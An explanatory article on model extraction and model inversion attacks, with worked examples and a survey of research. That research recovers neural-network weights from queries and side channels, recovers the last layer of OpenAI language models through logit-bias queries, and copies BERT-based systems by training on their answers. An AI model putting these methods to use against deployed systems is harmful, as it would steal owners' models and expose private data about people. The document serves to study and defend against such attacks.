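# Model extraction and model inversion: why machine learning security has no settled names for stealing a model and recovering its data

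## What does each attack take from a model?

Model extraction and model inversion are attacks on machine learning models, the trained programs behind spam filters, face recognition and chatbots. In the most common usage, model extraction gives an attacker a copy of the model, while model inversion reveals information about its training data. Both are studied in adversarial machine learning, the field concerned with deliberate attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The two names appeared in research in the mid-2010s, and researchers still disagree about which attacks each one covers. Much of the disagreement stems from what a model consists of and how much of it an outsider can work out.

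### Models, weights and training data

A model in this sense is a mathematical function. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) write it as f: X → Y. Each input in X is a list of d values called features, such as a patient's age and medical history, or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The output in Y can be a number, such as a suggested drug dose, or a class label, such as "spam" or the name of a person in a picture. Many classifiers also return confidence values, the probabilities they assign to the possible labels.

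A model computes its output from its input using a calculation with a fixed form, the architecture, and a set of adjustable numbers, the weights or parameters. A developer chooses the architecture, and a training algorithm then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples with known answers, the training data. The simplest models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had about 40 weights on average, a face-recognition model in the same paper had 412,160, and large language models have billions. After training, the architecture and weights are enough to produce every output, so the owner can keep the training data private. But the weights still carry traces of that data because training fitted them to it.

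An attacker may want several things from a model, one of which is its weights. Working them out from the model's outputs, or from physical traces such as the electromagnetic emissions of the chip that runs it, has no settled name, but "weight recovery" is a plain description. Often an attacker needs only to copy the model's behaviour. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe the usual method, in which the attacker sends many inputs to the target model, collects the answers and trains a new model, the surrogate, to reproduce them. The surrogate can act much like the original even with entirely different weights and a different architecture.

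Other attackers want data. They may try to recover a whole training record, or one sensitive entry in the record of someone they already know a lot about. They may also want an input that a user gave the model after training, such as medical details a patient entered to get a prediction, even if that input was never in the training data.

An attacker could also get the model by breaking into a server and copying the file of weights, but that is an ordinary computer break-in. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) exclude attackers who bypass a login or exploit a bug in the server's software, on the grounds that security researchers already know those threats. They and Tramèr and colleagues study attackers who use the model through the same interface as any paying customer.

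### Queries and access

A query is one input sent to the target model together with the output that comes back. Companies that host models sell queries. When Tramèr and colleagues surveyed the market in 2016, Google charged at least $0.50 per thousand. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's architecture and weights, typically because the owner lets users download the model.

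Black-box interfaces differ in how much information they reveal. A confidence value with many decimal places reveals far more than a class label alone, and nearly all the services in the survey returned confidence values. Attacks also differ in whether the attacker must see one answer before choosing the next query. If not, the attacker can send all the queries in a single batch.

Researchers define "white-box" access differently. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) call access white-box when anyone can download the model, and assume the training data stay secret. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, which leaves no training data to infer. Someone who has the weights and wants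 the data is therefore a white-box attacker in the 2015 paper but a "gray-box" attacker, one with partial knowledge, in the NIST taxonomy. The narrower sense, in which white-box access means knowing the architecture and the weights, is more useful for comparing extraction with inversion.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic runs a model that estimates whether a patient will need a high dose of some drug. It uses two yes-or-no features: x1 is 1 if the patient carries a certain genetic marker and 0 if not, and x2 is 1 if the patient is over 65 and 0 if not. The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest and most widely used classifiers. It first computes a weighted sum,

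z = 2·x1 − 1·x2 + 0.5,

and then converts z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The number z is the log-odds of p, that is, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Anyone who sees p can therefore calculate z, and the conversion hides nothing.

An attacker who has black-box access and knows the type of model can write the sum as z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, with three unknown weights (counting the constant b). Three queries about invented patients are enough to find them.

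| Query (x1, x2) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w1 + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w2 + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting b from the other two equations gives w1 = 2 and w2 = −1, and the attacker now has the clinic's model. Rounding the probabilities to three decimals introduces a small error (the logarithm of 0.622/0.378 is about 0.498, not 0.5), most of which would disappear if the interface returned more digits.

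The same arithmetic works with more features. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknown weights, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries are necessary and sufficient to extract it. They trained such models on a range of public datasets and extracted each one. The attack took 41 queries on average and never more than 113, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices, the attack would have cost under ten cents. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used, so a model fitted to a million expensive records costs no more to copy than one fitted to a hundred. Neural networks produce nonlinear equations, which need other methods.

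The example also shows the difference between recovering a model's weights and copying its behaviour. Suppose the clinic stopped returning probabilities and answered only "high dose" when p is above 0.5 and "normal dose" otherwise. The probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when z is positive, so a model with z = 4·x1 − 2·x2 + 1 would give the same answer for every patient. An attacker could not find out which of the two models the clinic owns, however many queries they made. They could still build a copy that gives the same answers as the original, which for many purposes would be just as useful. Tramèr and colleagues score their attacks by how often the copy's answers match the target's, both on realistic test inputs and on inputs drawn at random from the whole range. When they hid the confidence values, their attacks still produced copies that matched the targets on more than 99 percent of inputs,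 but needed up to a hundred times as many queries.

Now reverse the problem. The attacker has the weights and wants to learn something about a real patient. The patient is over 65, so x2 = 1, and the attacker has seen that the model returned 0.818 for this patient, perhaps on a printed report. The log-odds of 0.818 are about 1.5, which gives

2·x1 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5,

and so x1 = 1. The patient carries the genetic marker.

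The attacker did not strictly need the weights here. Querying the model with (0, 1) returns 0.378 and querying it with (1, 1) returns 0.818, and only the second answer matches the report. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart describe the same general procedure, in which the attacker tries each possible value of the unknown feature, runs the model, and keeps the value that best explains what the attacker already knows. Unlike in this example, the attacker usually knows the patient's actual outcome, such as the dose a doctor finally settled on, and not the model's output. The procedure therefore allows for the model's typical error and for how common each value is in the population, and its result is a best guess. Trying every candidate is easy for a genetic marker with three variants but infeasible for a photograph with some ten thousand pixels. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and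 colleagues, 2014) had introduced the method under the name "model inversion", for inferring genetic markers from doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

How much the output reveals depends on the patient as well as the interface. If the clinic returns only "high dose" or "normal dose", an attacker can still work out whether a patient over 65 has the marker, because the answer is "high dose" with the marker and "normal dose" without it. For a younger patient, both probabilities, 0.622 and 0.924, are above one half, so the answer is "high dose" either way and the attacker learns nothing about the marker. Neither calculation depends on whether the patient's record was in the training data.

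### Two victims and two names

A model normally computes a probability from its weights and an input. Both calculations use the same equation but work backwards from an output. In the first half of the example, the attacker knew the inputs and solved for the weights, and in the second half, the attacker knew the weights and solved for part of an input. A mathematician could fairly call either one an inverse problem, so the word "inversion" doesn't distinguish between them. "Extraction" is just as ambiguous because an attacker can extract either weights or data from a model, and Wang and Luan list "training data extraction" among the attacks on data.

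The two attacks harm different people. An attacker who solves for the weights uses made-up patients and learns nothing private about anyone. This harms the clinic, or whichever company built the model and hoped to recover the cost of training by charging for queries. If the model is a spam filter or a fraud detector, the attacker can also test messages against the copy in private until one gets through. An attacker who solves for the genetic marker may not harm the owner, and may even have paid for the queries. This attack harms a patient, who may never have dealt with the model's owner and has no way of noticing the attack.

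The usual convention is that extraction takes the model and inversion takes data. Wang and Luan express this with arrows. Model inversion goes from model to data and tries to "run the model backward", as they put it, while model extraction goes from model to model. Vassilev and colleagues similarly separate attacks on "model privacy", where they place extraction, from attacks on "data privacy", where they discuss inversion. "Model stealing" is a common synonym for extraction, and both terms usually cover recovering a model's weights as well as copying its behaviour.

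The convention sorts attacks by their target, but a single operation can target both the model and its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used extraction to prepare for inverting a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. An earlier black-box inversion attack needed about 20,600 queries to produce a recognisable image of one person, or around 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr's team instead extracted an approximate copy with 41,216 queries and inverted the copy on their own computer, obtaining all 40 faces with roughly a twentieth of the queries.

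Stealing a kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, comes close to recovering its training data, because the model stores examples from that data and compares each new input with them. When Tramèr and colleagues solved for the unknowns of such a model, built on 20 images of handwritten digits, the solution included recognisable versions of the digits. Under the convention, this attack counts as model extraction even though it also exposed training data.

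The names are sometimes used more narrowly or more broadly than the convention allows. For most of its length, *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) uses "model inversion attack" only for inferring a sensitive attribute of a particular person, as in the example of the genetic marker. Song's slides from the South Korean university KAIST, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, which discuss the 2015 paper of the same title, list "Model Stealing" and "Weight Stealing" under the heading "Model Inversion Attacks", a usage that makes both halves of the clinic example inversion.

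## How can a model's weights be recovered from outside?

An attacker could solve for the clinic's three weights because each answer supplied one simple equation. Larger models produce harder equations, and neural networks with many layers need a different method. Researchers have recovered complete small networks from their outputs alone, but only the final layer of commercial language models.

### Solving equations

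The d + 1 queries used to recover a logistic regression must be linearly independent, meaning that none of the resulting equations follows from the others. If every query to the clinic's model gave both features the same value, an attacker could work out the sum w1 + w2 but not the two weights separately. Randomly chosen queries are almost always independent.

A model with more than two classes has d + 1 weights for each class, and its equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically, adjusting guessed weights until the resulting probabilities matched the answers they had collected. One query per unknown weight was enough. They used the same method to copy a small neural network with 2,225 weights, and the copy agreed with the original on 98.7 percent of test inputs after 2,225 queries and 99.96 percent after 11,125. For neural networks, however, the numerical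 search can end with weights that fit the collected answers only approximately.

The team also tested two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, on models they had trained in their own accounts. One Amazon model recognised handwritten digits from 64 features. It had ten classes and so 10 × 65 = 650 weights, which the team recovered with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for $0.07. A second model, which predicted income, took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. Amazon sorted this model's numeric features into bins, so the team first found the bin edges by varying one feature at a time until the output jumped. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested. BigML let its customers sell access to decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of tests on the features and have thresholds instead of weights. The team reconstructed a credit-scoring tree with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes,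 using the confidence values to tell which branch each query had followed.

### Kinks in a network's output

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result, z, through an activation function. Research on weight recovery has focused on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that returns max(0, z). A ReLU unit is off, meaning it outputs 0, when z is negative, and it outputs z when z is positive.

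As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is linear, and its output changes at a constant rate as the input changes. When a unit switches, the rate changes abruptly. The output is therefore piecewise linear, with straight pieces that meet at kinks, and at each kink some unit's z is exactly zero. The simplest example has one input and one unit:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 4)

The unit has weight 2 and bias −4, and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. The function is 0 up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 6. An attacker who queries x = 0, 1, 3 and 4 gets 0, 0, 6 and 12. The line through the first two points crosses the line through the last two at the kink, x = 2.

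With two inputs, a kink also reveals how a unit's weights compare with each other. The function

f(x1, x2) = 3·max(0, 2·x1 − 6·x2 − 4)

has a kink at the point (2, 0). The attacker measures the slope just before and just after this point in three directions.

| Direction of movement | Slope before | Slope after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 increases | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| x2 increases | −18 | 0 | 18 |
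| both increase equally | −12 | 0 | 12 |

The first two changes show that the weight on x2 is three times as large as the weight on x1. The third shows that they have opposite signs, since weights with the same sign would have produced a change of 6 + 18 = 24. The weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to −3. Because z is zero at (2, 0), the bias on the same scale is −2.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a working attack on networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the input and the output layer). They searched for kinks along a straight line through the input space, measured the changes in slope at each kink, and then solved linear equations to recover the output layer.

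The kink does not determine the overall sign of a unit's weights and bias. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −3 and bias −2 switches at the same points as a unit with weights −1 and 3 and bias 2, and both cause the same change of slope, but each is on where the other is off. To tell them apart, Jagielski's team moved the input so that only this unit's z changed and checked on which side of the kink the output responded. This method relies on the network having more inputs than hidden units.

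On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the attack needed about 150,000 queries to recover 12,500 weights and 1.2 million to recover 100,000. The smaller copies gave the same label as the original for all 10,000 test images, and the largest gave a different label for two.

### What outputs cannot reveal

Even a perfect attack of this kind does not determine the original weights, because different weights can produce the same function. For example,

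3·max(0, 2x − 4) = 6·max(0, x − 2).

Both sides are 0 up to x = 2 and equal 6x − 12 beyond it. In general, an owner could multiply all the weights and the bias of a ReLU unit by any positive number c and divide the weights on its output by c without changing any answer. A negative c would not work, because max(0, −z) does not equal −max(0, z). So an attacker can ignore a unit's scale but has to find its sign.

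Reordering the units of a layer also leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as long as each unit's connections move with it. A layer of 20 units has about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) adds that an owner could merge two identical units, or delete a unit whose output the next layer doesn't use, and no query would detect the change.

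Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction impossible for ReLU networks, because neurons can be rescaled and reordered without changing the network's output. They aim instead for a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output for every input. "Recovering the weights" from outputs always means recovering them up to these changes in scale and order. The differences don't matter to someone who only wants to use the model, but researchers measuring a recovery's accuracy must first bring both networks to the same scale and order.

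For some networks these rearrangements are the only ambiguity. According to Canales-Martínez and colleagues, Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs for all inputs determine the architecture and weights of a network with sigmoid units, which use a smooth S-shaped activation function, up to trivial changes. But nobody can query every input, and a high rate of agreement on a sample is much weaker evidence. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement between a network and a copy trained on its predicted labels does not identify the network's weights.

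Some networks defeat every attack that relies on queries. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that return zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs. If each input feature has 256 possible values, as a pixel typically does, and the output is nonzero only for the right combination of four features, an attacker may need on the order of 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, queries to find a nonzero output. Practical attacks assume that the target is not built like this.

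### From one hidden layer to many

In a deeper network, the attacker does not know which layer a kink comes from and controls the inputs of the later layers only indirectly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats this as a codebreaking problem. A block cipher scrambles a message in several rounds with a secret key, and cryptanalysts try to find the key by comparing the outputs for slightly different messages. A neural network similarly processes its input in several layers with secret weights, but it is not designed to resist such comparisons. The three researchers recovered the first layer, calculated its effect on any input, and then attacked the second layer as if it were the first.

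This approach, known as cryptanalytic extraction, was far more precise than earlier attacks. With about three million queries and less than an hour of computing, the team recovered a digit-recognition network of 100,480 weights so accurately that the copy's output was never off by more than one ten-millionth. However, that network had only one hidden layer. The deepest network in their experiments had three hidden layers and just 1,110 weights. The main obstacle was finding the signs of the units, because in most deeper layers the team had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of n units has 2ⁿ combinations.

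Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the need for this search. They nudged the input in a direction that changed one unit's z much more than the others'. The effect of that change reaches the output only if the unit is on. A single test can be wrong, so they combined results from 200 points for each unit. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, trained to classify small colour photographs, they found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

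The network had about 1.2 million weights, but the experiment did not fully recover them, because it assumed that the attacker already knew the size of each one. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out this assumption and reports that the existing method for finding the sizes failed in practice beyond the third layer. The paper traces the failure to two causes. In deep layers the kinks often supplied too few independent equations, and kinks from even deeper layers could be mistaken for those of the layer under attack. After correcting for both, the paper's attack recovered nearly all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, using only the networks' outputs.

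All these attacks need numerical outputs. If a service returns only a label, the attacker cannot measure slopes but can still find the boundary where the label changes. In a ReLU network this boundary also consists of straight pieces, and it bends where a unit switches. An attacker who finds enough bends can work out a unit's weights up to scale and sign. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) calculated the signs from the bends already collected, without further queries, and so completed the first full label-only attack on deep networks trained on real data. They measured success on 100,000 random inputs, which look like noise, so the figure in the table below does not directly measure how often the copies agree with the original networks on real images.

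Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights across an image, followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Pooling hides many of the kinks that the earlier attacks need. In *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that pooling also creates new kinks, at inputs where two values tie for the largest, and that these reveal the weights more efficiently. They recovered a reduced version of LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network from 1998, with about 210 million queries. In a standard modern version, they recovered the convolutional layers and 93.33 percent of the weights in the next layer. They could not recover the rest because some units never switched.

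| Attack | Hidden layers | Size | Answers used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 | 128 units, 100,480 weights | raw numbers | all weights |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | 8 | 8 units per layer, up to 25,000 weights | raw numbers | nearly all weights; outputs within 0.04 percent on 73 percent of the input space |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 | reduced LeNet-5, about 11,000 weights | raw numbers | all weights |
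| Ito and colleagues | 4 or 6 | 16 units per layer | labels only | more than 98 percent of labels agree |

Depth limits these attacks more than the number of weights does. In the largest eight-layer network in the table, more than 24,500 of the 25,000 weights connect the 3,072 inputs to the first layer, and the other seven layers have only about 500 in total. Complete recovery from outputs is therefore possible for shallow networks with 100,000 weights or more and for deep networks with very narrow layers, both far below the scale of a modern image classifier.

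Most of the attacks also require the attacker to know the architecture, submit arbitrary numbers as input and receive answers computed with 64-bit precision. Researchers have started to relax these conditions. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked out the architecture of convolutional layers from the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights. They got it right for every network they tested, whether it returned numerical outputs or only labels. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) reduced rounding errors by combining all the numbers in a network's output, which change slope in the same pattern, scaled differently, when one unit switches. This improved recovery mainly at 32-bit precision, whereas many deployed models use 16 bits or fewer.

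### The last layer of a language model

The language models behind chatbots are transformers, a type of network on which kink-based attacks do not work. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list several reasons in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Users submit tokens (words or parts of words) rather than numbers, so an attacker cannot make a small change to an input. Many transformers use activation functions other than ReLU, and these models are far larger than any network recovered before. The team therefore started from the model's output end.

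For each prompt, a transformer computes a hidden vector g of h numbers, where h is the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies g by a weight matrix W to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h is a few thousand in typical open models.

This difference in size is what the attack exploits. Suppose that h is 2, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the last layer turns the hidden vector (a, b) into the logits

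(a, b, a + b, 2a − b).

For every prompt, the third logit is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. An attacker who collects the lists of logits for many prompts can therefore express all of them as weighted sums of any two independent lists. The matrix made by stacking the lists has rank 2, and this rank is the hidden dimension. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true hidden dimension. Rounding errors make this limit hard to see, so the team looked for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each further dimension contributes.

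The attacker can also recover W from the stacked lists, up to an unknown invertible h × h matrix G. No output can determine G, because W·g = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·g). This ambiguity resembles the rescaling of ReLU units but is larger, since G can mix all the hidden numbers together. For a hidden dimension of 2,048, G contains about 4.2 million unknown values. The attacker can narrow G down because transformers normalise g before the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains this refinement, which comes from the 2024 paper. Normalisation puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, whose shape determines G up to a rotation or reflection.

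No commercial service returned full lists of logits, but OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five, and compared each with the token that had previously been most likely. They then subtracted the bias to find the differences between the logits. They repeated this for the whole vocabulary to obtain a complete list for each prompt.

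| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had permitted the tests and confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. For ada and babbage, the team also compared the recovered layer with the real one and found them nearly identical after allowing for G. They then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the team had proposed was to stop users from combining biases with log probabilities in the same query, because the combination makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no immediate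 practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second one.

Withholding the probabilities does not fully prevent logits from leaking, because an attacker with biases alone can still raise a token's logit step by step until the model outputs that token. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that this can reveal the actual values of logits, whereas complete log probabilities give only the differences between them. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between representable numbers widen at each power of two. The researchers determined the logits by observing how rounding affects which token the model chooses. In a separate experiment, they recovered the entire last layer of a small model from the chosen tokens alone, again up to an invertible matrix.

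Researchers have also begun to recover the inner parts of transformers, so far only in laboratory settings. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives guarantees for a simplified version of attention, the component that combines information from different tokens. According to *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), the number of queries needed to recover a single attention head grows with the square of the input dimension. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) goes furthest, describing how to recover a complete block, including several attention heads and the layers of ordinary units that follow them. The attacker knows the architecture, chooses the inputs and sees only the output for the last token. A commercial model stacks dozens of such blocks, and its users see only the last block's output.

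### Measuring the hardware

Companies also sell devices that contain models, such as smart cameras and drones. A buyer may be unable to read the weights from the device's memory but can measure the chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions while it runs. These depend slightly on the data the chip processes, for example on how many bits flip between 0 and 1 at each step. Attacks that use such physical measurements are called side-channel attacks.

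*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) studies the standard method, correlation power analysis, which cryptographers developed to steal secret keys. The attacker records the power consumption of the chip running the model for many known inputs. They guess the value of one weight, calculate how many bits would flip for each input if the guess were right, and check how well these predictions correlate with the recordings. They repeat this for other possible values, keep the one whose predictions correlate best, and move on to the next weight.

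Researchers disagree about how much of a network this method can recover. In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues credited an electromagnetic attack by Batina and colleagues with recovering networks of essentially any depth, but with errors more than 2,000 times larger than those of Jagielski's query attack. Qaiss and colleagues, however, write that earlier attacks recovered only toy examples or the first layers of larger networks, and that they know of none that extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from such a device.

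To find out why, they simulated an ideal attacker with noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to steal the key of AES, a widely used cipher. Making a working copy of an eight-layer convolutional network took 5,000, and copying VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers, took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count, 200,000 recordings were not enough. The network figures are for copies that classify about as accurately as the original. Recovering the exact weights of even simple networks could take more than 150,000 recordings.

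Rounding is part of the difficulty. In the 16-bit format that the networks used, the next number after 8 is about 8.008, so adding either 0.001 or 0.002 to 8 gives 8. Two different guesses for a weight can therefore predict the same bit flips. The attacker also needs variation in the data to tell the guesses apart, but the data vary less with each layer because a classifier discards most of the information in its input. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million recordings.

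An attacker whose program runs on the same computer as the model can use memory as a side channel. Programs often share a cache, a small and fast store for recently used data, and the time it takes to read from the cache reveals what another program has been doing. Such attacks mostly reveal the model's architecture. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues cite one that found the size of every hidden layer of a language model running on the same server. In most query attacks, the attacker has to assume this information from the start.

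## Why does weight recovery have many names and no standard one?

The attacks in the previous section are all meant to recover a model's weights, but researchers seldom give that goal its own name. They usually call it "model extraction" or "model stealing", terms they also use for attacks that reveal no weights.

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on these attacks and the defences against them. It adopts "model stealing (extraction) attack" as the most common term and lists seven others with the same meaning: reverse-engineering, copy, exploratory, inference, duplication, mimicking and model approximation attacks. It also lists eleven alternatives to "substitute model", its term for the attacker's imitation of the target, including "copycat network", "knockoff model" and "student model".

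For each synonym, the survey cites a paper that uses it, but these papers describe different attacks. For "reverse-engineering attack", it cites a 2005 paper in which Lowd and Meek recovered the weights of simple two-class models. For five of the other names, it cites papers in which the attacker trains an imitation on the target's answers. The paper cited for "duplication attack" only improves on an existing attack, so the survey leaves that paper unclassified. "Inference attack" is also ambiguous, because privacy researchers use "inference" for attacks that deduce facts about the training data.

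### Weights, architecture, settings and behaviour

Oliynyk and colleagues separate attacks that steal a model's exact properties from attacks that steal its approximate behaviour. The exact properties are the weights, the architecture and the training hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training).

Hyperparameters can be worth stealing even when the attacker already has the weights. Many training methods minimise the model's error plus a penalty on large weights, and the developer picks a number λ that controls the strength of the penalty. Take a model with a single weight w, and suppose that training minimises

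(w − 3)² + λw².

At the minimum the slope is zero, so 2(w − 3) + 2λw = 0 and λ = (3 − w)/w. An attacker who knows the error term and sees that the trained weight is 2 can conclude that the developer set λ to 0.5. Wang and Gong used this kind of calculation on several types of model, according to the survey. Oh and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict a target's architecture and some of its training settings, such as the optimisation algorithm.

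An attacker who knows a model's architecture and recovers its weights also gets its behaviour, but copying the behaviour doesn't reveal the weights. Weight recovery therefore fits under the same heading as behaviour copying, but a reader who sees only the heading can't tell which one an attacker achieved.

Even a single researcher may define model extraction in two ways, as Nicolas Papernot did in two posts he co-wrote for the same security blog within seven weeks. Krishna and Papernot (2020) described extraction in April, in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, as making a local copy that performs as much like the target as possible. In May, Jagielski and Papernot (2020) wrote in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* that attackers cannot see a model's internals and that "the goal of model extraction is to recover these details." Yet the standard method they then describe,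 training a copy on the target's answers, does not recover the internals.

### How close is the copy?

Jagielski and colleagues tried to organize the field by ranking copies from most to least precise. An exact copy has the same architecture and weights as the target, and a functionally equivalent copy gives the same output for every input. A high-fidelity copy only has to agree with the target on inputs of a chosen kind, such as ordinary photographs. Task accuracy requires the copy to be right as often as the target, whether or not the two agree.

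The last two grades can conflict. Suppose a model chooses between two answers for each of 100 patients and gets 90 right, and we compare three copies of it.

| Copy | Right answers | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the target's answer for every patient | 90 | 100 |
| Corrects five of the target's ten mistakes and repeats the other five | 95 | 95 |
| Makes ten mistakes, all about different patients from the target's | 90 | 80 |

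The second copy would better suit someone who wants to stop paying for queries, while the first would better suit someone who plans to use it to find inputs that fool the target, because it shares the target's mistakes. The third is exactly as accurate as the target but resembles it least. The measures lack fixed names too. The survey lists "extraction accuracy" as a synonym for fidelity, although fidelity and accuracy are separate columns in the table above.

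Jagielski and colleagues placed two of their own attacks on their scale, one that recovers weights directly and one that trains an imitation. They also placed earlier attacks on it, including *Knockoff Nets*, which trains an imitation on a target's probabilities.

| Grade | What the copy must match | Attacks that aim for it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | architecture and every weight | impossible for ReLU networks from outputs alone |
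| Functionally equivalent | the output for every input | Lowd and Meek (linear models); Tramèr and colleagues (decision trees); Batina and colleagues (side channel); Jagielski and colleagues (direct recovery) |
| High fidelity | the label on inputs of a chosen kind | Tramèr and colleagues (linear models and neural networks); Jagielski and colleagues (trained imitation) |
| Task accuracy | the share of right answers | *Knockoff Nets*; the same two attacks by Tramèr and by Jagielski and their colleagues |

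None of these grades works well as a name for weight recovery. Attackers cannot achieve "exact extraction" against most of the networks they study, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) leaves it out when summarising the scale. "Functionally equivalent extraction" comes closer, but it also covers copies of decision trees, which have no weights. Functional equivalence is also hard to verify. Jagielski and colleagues show that checking it for two neural networks is NP-hard even with the weights of both, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

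The scale also has no place for partial recovery. The attack on the last layer of two OpenAI models recovered actual weights, up to an unknown matrix, but produced no working copy to grade. Researchers also disagree about where well-known attacks belong. Jagielski and colleagues list Tramèr's attack on linear models as a learning attack aimed at accuracy and fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues list it under stolen weights, which seems more fitting because the attack solves equations.

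### Training a copy

Most attackers who want a copy train one. Their method resembles distillation, which developers use to transfer what a large model (the teacher) has learned to a smaller one (the student). For each input, the student computes probabilities for the possible answers, and the training algorithm changes the student's weights slightly to reduce the difference between these probabilities and the teacher's. After many inputs, the student's answers come to resemble the teacher's.

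Probabilities are more informative than labels. A teacher might give a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "cat", 0.09 for "dog" and 0.01 for "car", from which the student can learn that the animal looks more like a dog than a car. Developers often increase the small probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, the three probabilities become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. A chatbot usually returns text without probabilities, so the attacker trains the student to predict that text one token at a time.

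The attacker doesn't need realistic inputs. Krishna and Papernot attacked a target model that answered questions about short passages. Its developer had built it by further training BERT, a freely available language model. To copy it, they made passages and questions out of random words and trained a public BERT model on the target's answers. On real questions, the target scored 90.6 out of 100. The copy scored 79.1 with as many queries as the target had training examples, and 85.8 with up to ten times as many. When the passages came from Wikipedia and a simple program wrote the questions, the copy reached 89.4.

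These scores depended heavily on the public model. Copies that started from random weights and used a different architecture scored only 43.2 with nonsense passages and 54 with Wikipedia text. Much of the successful copy's performance therefore came from BERT, which the attacker could have downloaded without querying the target.

Krishna and Papernot distinguish this kind of attack from distillation. Someone distilling a model usually has its training data or something similar, sees its full output probabilities, and wants a smaller model. An attacker often has no such data, may see only labels, and cares more about the copy's accuracy than its size.

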